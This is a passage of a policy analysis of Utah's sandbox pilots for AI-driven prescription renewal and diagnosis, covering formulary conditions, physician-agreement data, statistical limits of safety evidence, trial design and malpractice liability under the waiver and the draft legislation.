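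The memorandum also proposed conditions for drugs that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had singled out:

| Drugs | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove them from the formulary |
| The blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Before every renewal, ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new interacting drugs and medical procedures, and send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first supply to 30 days. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician review twice a year |
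| Steroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | Ban autonomous renewal of short courses with a decreasing dose. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at 60 days and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic used for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at 90 days |

These restrictions are substantial. A patient taking apixaban would still see a doctor and have blood tests, and the AI would mainly handle renewals between those checks. But the proposals leave gaps. The memorandum does not mention ticagrelor, which is on the formulary and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel. It also omits furosemide and hydrochlorothiazide, diuretics on the formulary that can disturb the body's salts as chlorthalidone does.

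The state has confirmed only the first proposal, by removing flecainide, which was the only drug on the formulary that doctors use mainly to correct heart rhythm. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, another presentation to the board, lists better requirements for medical records and a clearer process for "certain drugs" among the pilot's improvements. Those changes may include Option B and the proposed conditions for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone, but the presentation does not give the terms of the changes. The FAQ's summary of contract changes mentions only the new phase-one threshold and the removal of flecainide and butalbital.

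### What outside reviewers asked for

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a March opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, recognised that the pilot had meaningful safeguards, including physician review for the first patients, escalation of complex cases and a ban on using patients' data for other purposes. But it found little evidence of how well the system performed before launch, and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. It also raised questions about who would be accountable for errors.

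Doctronic's main evidence in its proposal was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. Oskowitz and Matt Pavelle, the company's chief executive, co-wrote the study. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how the AI handles new complaints, which is a different task from noticing that a drug the patient already takes has become unsafe.

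The state has since responded to some of the criticism. It started an independent evaluation and began posting summaries of Doctronic's reports. It also formed an advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts, including Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford.

The article's other concern, that patients who renew online may miss check-ups, is harder to fix. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit, when they may also find an unrelated problem or offer preventive care. But easy online renewal could also prevent serious illness in patients who would otherwise have stopped taking the drug, so the overall effect depends on which patients use the service. The limit on consecutive renewals should preserve some visits, but the contract does not specify how many renewals are allowed.

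In a June letter to the medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in adult medicine, opposed removing prior review until independently validated evidence showed that autonomous renewals were safe, effective and equitable. It said the evidence should come from varied, real-world settings and include patients from underserved groups. It also wanted transparency, clear accountability and a system for reporting harm.

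In its letter, the college argued that doctors' agreement with the AI was not enough to establish safety. It said evaluators should also look for missed problems, medication errors and wrongful approvals or refusals. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. This bias could affect phase one, because a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding may agree with it more often than one who assesses the patient independently.

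Most of these conditions would be reasonable for any new medical technology, but the college also demands "appropriate physician oversight", which is ambiguous. Elsewhere in the letter, it objects to renewals without a physician's review at the time. If appropriate oversight requires that review, autonomous renewals could never meet the college's conditions, whatever the evidence. A successful pilot might eventually satisfy the college if regular checks afterwards would be enough.

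### The later pilots

By early April 2026, Utah had signed an agreement with Legion Health for an AI system that renews psychiatric prescriptions. The system cannot diagnose patients or start treatment, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the 12-month pilot as more specialised than Doctronic's. It covers only non-controlled maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. Doctronic's broader formulary already includes several of these, such as sertraline and fluoxetine.

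Prescribing from a short list still requires a careful patient history. The AI office's memorandum gave the example of a patient who takes an antidepressant and has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Taken alone, an antidepressant can trigger mania in some people with that condition, and a dispensing history might not reveal the diagnosis.

August AI, which makes a health companion app, will also renew existing prescriptions. Legion and August AI follow the same basic sequence as Doctronic. A physician reviews every renewal until the company meets the benchmarks in its agreement. The software can then send renewals directly to a pharmacist.

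Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. The software may choose only from approved skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The pilot excludes minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding and anyone with severe acne. The state calls the eligible cases "low-acuity", but the pilot appears to admit moderate acne too, because its cut-off excludes only scores above 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 normally means moderate.

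ASCO AI in Oncology reported stages of 100 and 500 patients for Nolla, compared here with Doctronic's current arrangements:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Issue first prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Physician approval before issue | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 100 patients |
| Physician review after issue | Every decision for 1,000 patients | Daily reviews, covering 500 patients |
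| Later sampling | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month | A sample each week |

The AI office's FAQ describes a somewhat different process for Nolla. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are weekly in the second, and the third uses monthly samples of at least 10 per cent. To advance, the AI must also agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no mandatory exclusions "across hundreds of cases". Reaching hundreds of cases would be difficult in a first stage of 100 patients unless many of them received more than one prescription.

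Nolla's numerical standard is still clearer than anything in Doctronic's original contract. It may not be very demanding, though, because Nolla said clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. The ban on missed exclusions is probably the more useful test, because without it a system could reach 95 per cent agreement through many easy cases while making a few dangerous errors.

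Nolla's pilot also has stricter rules for reporting harm. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and automatically returns every prescription to prior physician review. Doctronic's 2025 contract requires the company to report adverse outcomes but includes no separate deadline or automatic pause.

Expect Fitness's software will assess adult women's symptoms and design exercise and care plans for pelvic floor physical therapy. It will not prescribe drugs, so the risks are different from those of medication, but a poor assessment could still delay treatment for a more serious condition. Neither Expect Fitness nor August AI had started its pilot by 8 October 2026.

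### Expansion before the first phase ended

Utah widened the programme before its first prescribing pilot had completed phase one. It approved Legion's psychiatric renewals when Doctronic's service was only a few months old. Around the time of the June meeting, the AI office asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. By early October the state had also approved software that diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions, and doctors were still checking every Doctronic renewal.

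Running several pilots at once can be sensible. Acne treatment and blood pressure renewals raise different questions, and making Nolla wait for Doctronic would not necessarily have made Nolla's patients safer. Each prescribing pilot also starts with a physician approving every prescription. The state tightened Doctronic's pilot, removing drugs and extending phase one, even as the overall programme grew.

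Utah also applied some of what it learned to the newer agreements. Nolla's has numerical benchmarks and a faster response to harm, and the medical board's working group can now comment before approval. But these improvements came largely from criticism of how the state had launched Doctronic. Doctronic had not yet been allowed to issue autonomous renewals, so there were no results from them to draw on.

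The expansion also makes supervision more demanding. The AI office must read reports from every company, verify the main figures and decide when each system is ready to advance. It has to divide its attention between the new pilots and the first one, whose most difficult phases have not begun. The office now plans to have outside evaluators examine new proposals, which should help if they also have time to follow the pilots after launch.

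Nolla can apply to issue prescriptions without prior review after a first stage of only 100 patients, while Doctronic needs 250 prescriptions in a medication group. Utah's first autonomous prescription may therefore be for a new treatment, even though the state began with renewals because it considered the task narrow and the safety question simple to describe.

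## What the pilot data can and cannot show

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, when doctors were still approving every renewal. The doctors mostly agreed with the AI, which is some evidence that it makes sensible decisions but doesn't show much about whether patients were harmed or helped.

### How often doctors agreed

The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the rest to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory tests. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription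 refill pilot program in Utah* reported that at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of the escalations and called the rest overly cautious.

Neither publication gave the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare noted that the sample was small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

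| AI's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor queried it, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Second doctors cleared 43 of the 65 renewals that first doctors had queried, or about two-thirds. They did not review the renewals that first doctors had approved, so their decisions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had reviewed those too and queried 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have approved only 83 per cent of all renewals.

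Doctronic has said publicly that its results show 97 per cent agreement with human doctors, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter, Nonalgorithmic. Asking for a second opinion is reasonable, but 91 per cent is the better measure of how often a doctor agrees with a recommendation.

Both figures also leave out the escalations. Across all requests, the first doctor agreed with the AI about 85 per cent of the time. A fairly high score is easy to achieve because most requests are fine. A program that renewed everything would have scored about 74 per cent, assuming that doctors would have renewed the cases they thought the AI had escalated unnecessarily. Doctronic's AI did better, so it was separating some doubtful requests from safe ones.

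The State of Utah told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between doctors is a sensible benchmark because doctors often differ on whether a patient needs another blood test. But measuring it requires two doctors to separately judge the same ordinary mix of cases. The five-month figures don't allow this comparison because second doctors saw only the cases that first doctors had found doubtful.

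The AI office wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was not rushing to reduce unnecessary escalations. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might help patients, but the extra approvals would come from borderline cases, where mistakes are more likely. After such a change, the 91 per cent figure would apply to a version of the software that patients no longer used. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about such "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool significantly after approval without the same scrutiny.

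### The 500 urgent-care cases

Before the pilot, Doctronic gave Utah's regulators a study of urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2 per cent of the time, according to KSL, which leaves four mismatches in 500 cases.

But those patients had new problems and described them because they wanted treatment. A patient renewing a blood pressure drug may feel perfectly well, and the prescriber has to notice any reason to refuse the renewal, including one the patient doesn't know about. So an AI that is excellent at treating sore throats could still be mediocre at spotting a drug that has become unsafe for the patient.

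Matching treatment plans is also a lenient test. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 per cent of the visits, so in at least 18 per cent the plans matched even though the diagnoses differed. This may be harmless, because rest, fluids and a painkiller suit many minor illnesses, but it makes a matching plan weak evidence that the AI correctly identified the patient's condition.

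The pilot gives some idea of how well the urgent-care study's result carried over to real renewals. Doctors queried about one recommendation in 11 in the pilot, compared with fewer than one mismatch in 100 in the study. The two measures are not the same, but the gap is large enough that officials should not treat the study's 99.2 per cent match rate as an estimate of how accurately the AI renews prescriptions.

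### The figures to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published the findings in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

That is less than 26 per cent of requests, far below the 72 per cent that the AI recommended for renewal in the May results. The two figures probably measure different things. The May figures may exclude patients who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug outside the formulary before the AI could make a recommendation. The AI may also have started escalating more cases. The state should explain the difference, because completing a quarter of requests improves access much less than completing nearly three-quarters.

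Doctors also flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. That is about 2.2 per cent if they reviewed 600 renewals, and more if they reviewed fewer. This rate is close to the 3 per cent of recommendations that neither doctor approved in the May results. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 4 per cent.

The 2.2 per cent rate counts disagreements rather than injuries, and in phase one a doctor can stop a doubtful renewal before the pharmacy receives it. But if the rate stayed the same in phase two, about 22 of the 1,000 cases would be renewals that two doctors would have opposed, and patients could collect those drugs before any doctor had looked at the request.

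About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors on a published scale of medical risk, with results ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are useful because a simple count gives an overdue cholesterol test the same weight as a missed sign of internal bleeding. But they covered only the early cases, and Doctronic supplied the analysis.

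### What a clean record rules out

Doctronic says the pilot has caused no adverse events, and the AI office said in its three-month update that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. How reassuring this is depends on the number of renewals. If a serious event follows a fraction *p* of renewals, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper limit on the true rate when no events have been seen. This is called the rule of three.

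| Renewals with no serious event | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (one medication group in phase one) | 1.2 per cent, or 1 in 83 |
| 600 | 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200 |
| 2,250 (nine groups of 250) | 0.13 per cent, or 1 in 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000 |

A run of 250 renewals without a serious event could not rule out a serious-event rate of 1 in 83. That would be a terrible record, though there is no particular reason to think Doctronic's is that bad. Lower rates matter too, because software can reach far more patients than a single careless doctor. If the software renewed a million prescriptions a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 serious events.

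The AI completed fewer than 600 requests in nine months. At that pace, it would need more than 37 years to reach the required 30,000. One serious event before then would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

The calculation also overstates how much phase one can show, because it treats each renewal as a separate test. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients returning almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If each patient renewed two or three prescriptions, 250 renewals might represent only about 100 people. The state therefore made the phase-one test less strict in this respect when it switched from counting patients to counting prescriptions.

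A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if patients, like clients of Utah's legal sandbox, may not recognise harm. Because a doctor approves every renewal in phase one, the record reflects the combined work of the AI and the doctor and can't establish how safe the AI would be alone.

In phase three, doctors will review only a sample of renewals. Suppose the AI makes five serious errors in a month and doctors check a random 10 per cent of its decisions. The chance that they see none of the five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If they check 5 per cent, the lowest share the contract allows, that chance rises to 77 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, they would have to review about 45 per cent of renewals.

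Random samples are good for estimating how often common mistakes occur but poor for catching rare ones. Doctors could catch more dangerous errors by reviewing every renewal of a blood thinner and relatively few renewals of allergy tablets.

Utah officials seem to recognise the limits of these checks. On 24 November 2026 the AI office published draft legislation that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of a specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Phases two and three would therefore involve no meaningful review. The draft would still allow systems without such review under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which makes the evidence from phase one especially important.

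### Gaps in the design

The doctors who reviewed the AI's decisions in the five-month results work with Doctronic. They may have judged every case honestly, but the company benefits when they agree with its software. The state has begun an independent review, and Nonalgorithmic reported in November that 10 volunteer clinicians were conducting it instead of an official auditor. This is an improvement on the oversight the Associated Press described in July, when the programme's five-member board consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

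Ten volunteers could review the existing cases thoroughly. If two of them read each of 600 renewals, at ten minutes per reading, each volunteer would work about 20 hours. A larger service would need paid reviewers. The state should publish how it chose the cases, how often the volunteers disagreed with Doctronic's doctors, and why they disagreed.

Independent reviewers will not help much if they see the AI's answer before forming their own, because of the automation bias that the American College of Physicians warned about. Doctronic could easily address this by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random share of cases until the doctor had recorded a decision. If doctors agreed with the AI much less often in those cases, officials would know that the published agreement rate was too high.

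The reviewers also judged most renewals using information that the AI had collected. For example, the AI and the doctor might both approve a levothyroxine renewal because the patient reported feeling well, when a blood test would have shown that the dose was too high. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues noted that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", they wrote. Utah's draft legislation would not count a review by a clinician who had too little information to judge the case.

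The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its May memorandum that ordinary renewals often rely on limited information too. That is a fair response to a demand that the AI be perfect, but it compares AI renewal with usual care, and the pilot has no comparison group to test that claim. If the AI missed a problem in 2 per cent of renewals, it would be better than usual care if clinics missed problems in 4 per cent, but worse if they missed them in 1 per cent.

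Patients also chose to use Doctronic, so they may differ from other people who need renewals. They may be younger and healthier than average, which would make the AI look safer than it is. Or some may have come because their own doctor refused to renew a drug without a check-up, so the AI may be handling unusually risky requests. In the same memorandum, officials acknowledged "an unknown self-selection bias in users" and said the monitoring programme would address it. Monitoring can describe who uses the service, but it can't show what difference the service made without information about similar people who don't use it.

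The pilot's follow-up is also too short to catch some harms. The original agreement ran for 12 months, so a patient who renewed a 90-day supply in the tenth month would still have been taking it when the term ended. Too much thyroid hormone can weaken bones over years, and a missed check-up may not harm a patient until much later. Extending the pilot to Utah's three-year maximum would allow a far better study than the first five months did, but it would still miss some of these effects.

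There is even less evidence on benefits. At about three months, the AI office said it had no robust evidence because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. It plans to track how promptly patients get their drugs, whether they keep taking them, and what the service costs. The office sensibly chose to put safety first, but it need not wait to measure whether patients stay on their medication. Doctronic already checks dispensing records, so with patients' consent it could compare records from the months before and after each renewal.

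Such measurements matter because the case for the pilot depends heavily on missed medication. The AI office's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who can't afford their medicine, and easier renewals would not help them. Nobody yet knows how many of Doctronic's patients would otherwise have gone without treatment.

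### A pilot that could answer the question

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI has argued that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Utah could get much closer to that proof by adding to its phases a blinded test of the AI's decisions, followed by a randomised trial of patient outcomes.

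In the blinded test, independent clinicians would decide real requests without seeing the AI's answer. They would have each patient's medical records and recent laboratory results, including information the AI lacked. A separate panel would review every disagreement, also without knowing which decision came from the AI, and rate how much harm each mistake could have caused. If the AI wrongly approved about 2 per cent of requests, roughly 750 cases would be enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. Dangerous drugs would need their own samples, because 700 renewals of cholesterol tablets provide very little evidence about how the AI handles blood thinners.

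Officials should decide beforehand what result would allow the AI to advance. They could require that its rate of potentially serious errors be no higher than that of doctors handling similar requests. In its April reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce said Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one, which leaves the standard open to argument after the results are known.

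If the AI passed, the state could begin the trial. The trial would randomly assign consenting patients whose refills were about to run out to either AI renewal or usual renewal (through their own clinic or a human telehealth doctor). Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Recruiting through clinics and pharmacies as well as Doctronic's website would include people who might not have found the service themselves.

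A doctor could still review each AI renewal within a day, as phase two already allows. That would protect patients but make the AI look safer than it would be without review. The researchers should count any renewal that the doctor reversed as an error, whether or not the patient was harmed.

The main measure of benefit could be whether patients went a week or more without their medication in the next six months. For safety, researchers could count emergency visits and hospital admissions that an independent panel attributed to the drug or to a missed change in the patient's health. They should find these events by checking hospital and insurance records as well as by asking patients. Deaths and missed check-ups would also be worth tracking, though researchers could not learn much about deaths from a small trial.

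The number of patients needed depends on the size of the difference the state wants to detect. These estimates assume two equal groups, a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of reaching the right conclusion. The starting rates are illustrative:

| Aim | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall in treatment gaps from 20 to 15 per cent | About 1,800 |
| Rule out a rise of more than one percentage point in serious drug-related events, starting from 2 per cent | About 6,200 |
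| Rule out a rise of more than half a percentage point in the same events | About 25,000 |
| Detect a doubling of a rare harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | About 470,000 |

The first two aims may be achievable. Doctronic received an average of about 257 requests a month from January to September. If every request came from a different patient who was eligible and willing, recruiting 1,800 patients would take seven months and recruiting 6,200 would take about two years. Recruitment would be slower because many people return for several drugs, but Utah could speed it up by including other companies' renewal pilots or working with another state. Utah would need to report each system's results separately before combining them, because one company's software might be safe and another's dangerous.

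No plausible state trial could detect the rarest harms, so regulators would have to limit them by restricting the formulary and keep following patients after the trial. The company would also have to leave the software unchanged during the trial, or at least record each version and retest it after any major change.

A trial like this would cost far more than reading monthly reports and would probably need research-ethics review. Patients might also dislike being assigned to the slower option. A less intrusive trial would invite a random half of eligible patients to use the AI and compare the invited half with the rest. But if only a fifth of those invited used it, the average effect across the invited group would be a fifth as large, and the trial would need about 25 times as many patients to detect it.

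Randomly assigning some patients to usual care would also help settle the disagreement between the medical board and the AI office over what an ordinary renewal involves. Researchers could count how often doctors in the comparison group checked recent tests, asked about side effects or changed the prescription, and those counts would be useful even if the AI failed the trial.

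## Liability for harm done by a system under waiver

Utah's waiver protects Doctronic from the state's licensing division, but patients can still sue if a prescription renewal injures them. Winning would be difficult because malpractice law assumes that a clinician made the decision. Until mid-2026, Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and limited most patients to $200 in damages. The company has since changed those terms for Utah renewals. In November, the Utah AI office drafted legislation that would hold whoever controls an autonomous system accountable as a health care provider.

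### What a patient must prove

A patient who sues for malpractice must normally prove four things:

- The provider owed the patient a duty of care, usually because they had a provider-patient relationship.
- The provider fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful provider would have done in the same situation.
- That failure caused an injury.
- The injury led to losses that money can compensate, such as hospital bills, lost wages or pain.

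The patient usually needs another clinician to testify about the standard of care. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

When a doctor approves every renewal, the patient knows whose decision to challenge. Once the AI sends renewals to pharmacies itself, the doctor named on the prescription may never have seen the request. The patient would have to show that this doctor carelessly approved the AI's protocol or failed to supervise the AI, which is harder than showing that a doctor approved the wrong drug. The company could argue that it is not a health care provider and never owed the patient a doctor's duty. Michelle Mello of Stanford said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company bears a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked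 to yet".

The alternative is a product liability claim against the company that made or sold the software. The patient must prove that a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous, existed when the product left the company, and caused the injury. A defect can be a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. This kind of claim is attractive because patients often don't have to prove carelessness.

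Courts have often treated software as a service, which product liability rules do not cover. That may be changing, since in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a Character.AI chatbot to proceed. Even if a court allowed such a claim against Doctronic, one bad prescription renewal would not prove that the design is unsafe, because a generative model can respond differently to the same facts. The patient would probably have to use the company's test results and logs to identify a safer design. Doctronic also runs the software and can update it at any time, so the patient would need to know which version made the decision.

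Judges may be able to adapt existing rules. *Legal Exposure for Cybermedicine*, an early law review article on internet medicine, predicted that not every online dispute would require radical changes to malpractice law. But autonomous prescribing is a harder case than a doctor giving advice by email, and slides from the State of Utah describe liability and any standard of care for AI as unsettled.

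### What the waiver removes

A waiver could protect a company from state discipline, fines or private lawsuits. Doctronic's contract mostly protects against discipline. The Division of Professional Licensing will not act against unlicensed practice, and will not pursue doctors for "unprofessional conduct" when they are only the named prescriber for a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for professionals responsible for the pilots are "untouched". That may be true of the standards themselves, but the division has promised not to enforce some of them where doctors are least involved.

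State law lets an agreement reduce civil fines, but Doctronic's contract has no separate clause doing so. The division's promise covers its own penalties, and other state agencies can still pursue the company. If Doctronic breaks the terms, it can propose a plan to fix the problem. The AI office cancels the agreement if the plan is inadequate.

The contract does not restrict private lawsuits, and it states twice that injured people keep whatever legal remedies they have. These provisions create no new remedies, so they would not help a patient if courts decided that a software company could not commit malpractice. Doctronic must also cover any losses that the AI office and the division suffer from claims over the pilot.

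The waiver could also make a lawsuit harder to win. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to create medical records and make them available to patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempted Doctronic's AI from that requirement. Doctronic promised in the same contract to log every decision point for review. Those logs might be better evidence than a doctor's brief notes, but the company holds them, and a patient might have to sue to see them.

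### Doctronic's terms of service

Before the pilot, Doctronic offered a chatbot that gave health information and told people to check it with their own doctor. Doctronic described the service as "frequently incorrect" in its March 2024 terms (Doctronic, 2024). Broad disclaimers made some sense for that product, but much less once the software could authorise a drug.

In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed the terms Doctronic was then using. The company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor-patient relationship. It also capped damages at $200 or the patient's last six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

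A court might have refused to enforce these terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), for example, the California Supreme Court rejected a hospital's requirement that patients give up negligence claims to be admitted. But a patient who read Doctronic's terms could easily have concluded that suing was pointless, and few lawyers would take a serious injury case if recovery might be limited to $200.

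The AI office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer entirely. For renewals, it also proposed deleting the denial of a doctor-patient relationship and lifting the damages cap on claims. By 27 June, about seven weeks later, Doctronic had made most of these changes to its *Terms of Service*, including removing the malpractice disclaimer. Under the new terms, patients using the Utah service have a doctor-patient relationship with the physician of record whether or not that physician reviews the renewal, and each renewal counts as that physician's practice of medicine.

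This gives patients a clearer claim against the physician, but not necessarily against Doctronic. The physicians belong to affiliated medical practices, so the company could argue that it supplied only the technology. It would be odd for a doctor who never saw a request to carry more legal risk than the company whose software approved it.

Doctronic also replaced the $200 cap with a new one. The version of its *Terms of Service* in use on 22 November caps its total liability for Utah renewals at the limits of the relevant insurance. The terms still exclude "consequential" and punitive damages where the law allows, and lawyers could argue over whether lost wages are consequential. Most disputes must go to private arbitration, with no jury and no class actions. Patients can opt out of arbitration by writing to the company within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, but that deadline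 will probably pass long before they know they have been injured.

Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but it is a poor way to settle new legal questions because its decisions are usually private and do not bind courts. The state could also miss useful information, because Doctronic must report any "legal action filed" against it after the pilot ends, but the contract does not specify whether that includes arbitration.

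### How much the insurance covers

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace. The company has not published the limit in its terms, so patients agree to a cap without knowing the amount.

The AI office says that before enrolling a patient, every company in its pilots must insure itself against AI-related malpractice or set aside its own money. Doctronic's 2025 contract requires only that the company have adequate financial resources. Officials ask applicants for their insurance policies before negotiating an agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, so they may know Doctronic's coverage limit even though patients do not.

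The limit is especially important for software because one faulty update could injure many people in the same way. Suppose a policy paid up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, which are common limits for an individual American doctor. If an error caused 30 patients to lose $300,000 each, losses would total $9 million and the policy would cover only a third. A self-insured start-up might run out of money before paying even that much. Financial regulators often check in advance that a firm can compensate its customers, and Utah could do the same by setting and publishing a minimum amount of cover per patient.

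### The November 2026 draft

On 24 November 2026, the AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language titled "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for the 2027 legislative session. The office described it as "not set in stone". According to Nonalgorithmic, it divides clinical AI into three classes, which correspond roughly to the phases of Doctronic's pilot:

| Class | What the system does | Closest phase |
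|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Suggests an action, which happens only if a licensed provider decides to take it | One |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the decision, under an approved written protocol | Two |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Three |

Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider checks each output before it reaches the patient and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes reviews that only confirm that the system ran or that a form is complete, reviews by clinicians who have too many cases or too little time or information, and arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it. A company whose doctor approved hundreds of outputs an hour would therefore still be subject to the stricter rules.

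Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. This ban would stop officials from waiving private claims in future agreements, but it would change little for Doctronic, whose contract already preserves them.

The bigger change is that patients could sue whoever controls a system for malpractice, as they would a health care provider, if the system acts before a clinician reviews its decision. This would include the developer and anyone else with the power, formally or in practice, to set the system up, steer it, restrict it or switch it off. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Utah normally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the fault, so this would significantly help patients who cannot tell which company caused the error.

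A clinician who acted on a mistaken AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect hospitals or developers.

The presumption is fair to a doctor whom the software misled, but it could also make doctors less willing to overrule the AI, because it apparently covers only those who follow the AI's recommendation. Jurors may already be hard on doctors who disagree with a correct AI. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 73 per cent did when an AI had flagged the bleed. That figure fell to 49 per cent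 when they learned that half the AI's flags were false alarms. If Doctronic's reviewers feared lawsuits for overruling the AI, the pilot's agreement rates would be weaker evidence of safety.

### A missed drug interaction

Doctronic's original formulary includes both nitroglycerin, which treats chest pain, and sildenafil, which treats erectile dysfunction. Taking them together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose a man asks the AI to renew his sildenafil and mentions that he also takes nitroglycerin. The AI misses the interaction and sends the renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor reviewing it first. The pharmacist misses it too. The man takes both drugs and has a heart attack, which costs him $200,000 in hospital bills and lost wages. A fair award for his pain would be another $100,000.

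Under the original terms, Doctronic could argue that it had no doctor-patient relationship with him, could not be liable for malpractice and owed him at most $200. He would have to persuade a judge or arbitrator to disregard those terms. He could try to sue the named prescriber, who had never seen his request, or bring a product claim, for which he would have to show that a safer design would have caught the interaction. Doctronic's promise in its contract to check all of a patient's medicines for interactions would help him, but the pharmacist might still be the easiest person to sue.

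Under the draft, he could sue Doctronic for malpractice without first proving that software is a product or that the company is a doctor. He would still have to prove that the renewal fell below the standard of care and caused his heart attack. An expert could testify that a careful prescriber who knew about the nitroglycerin would not have renewed the sildenafil. If he won, he could recover the full $300,000 from Doctronic, which could then seek contributions from others.

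His case would be much weaker if he had hidden the nitroglycerin. If he had forgotten it, the dispute would be about whether the AI asked clear questions and checked his dispensing history properly. If a doctor had approved the renewal with nitroglycerin listed on the screen, the doctor would probably lose the presumption because the error was visible.

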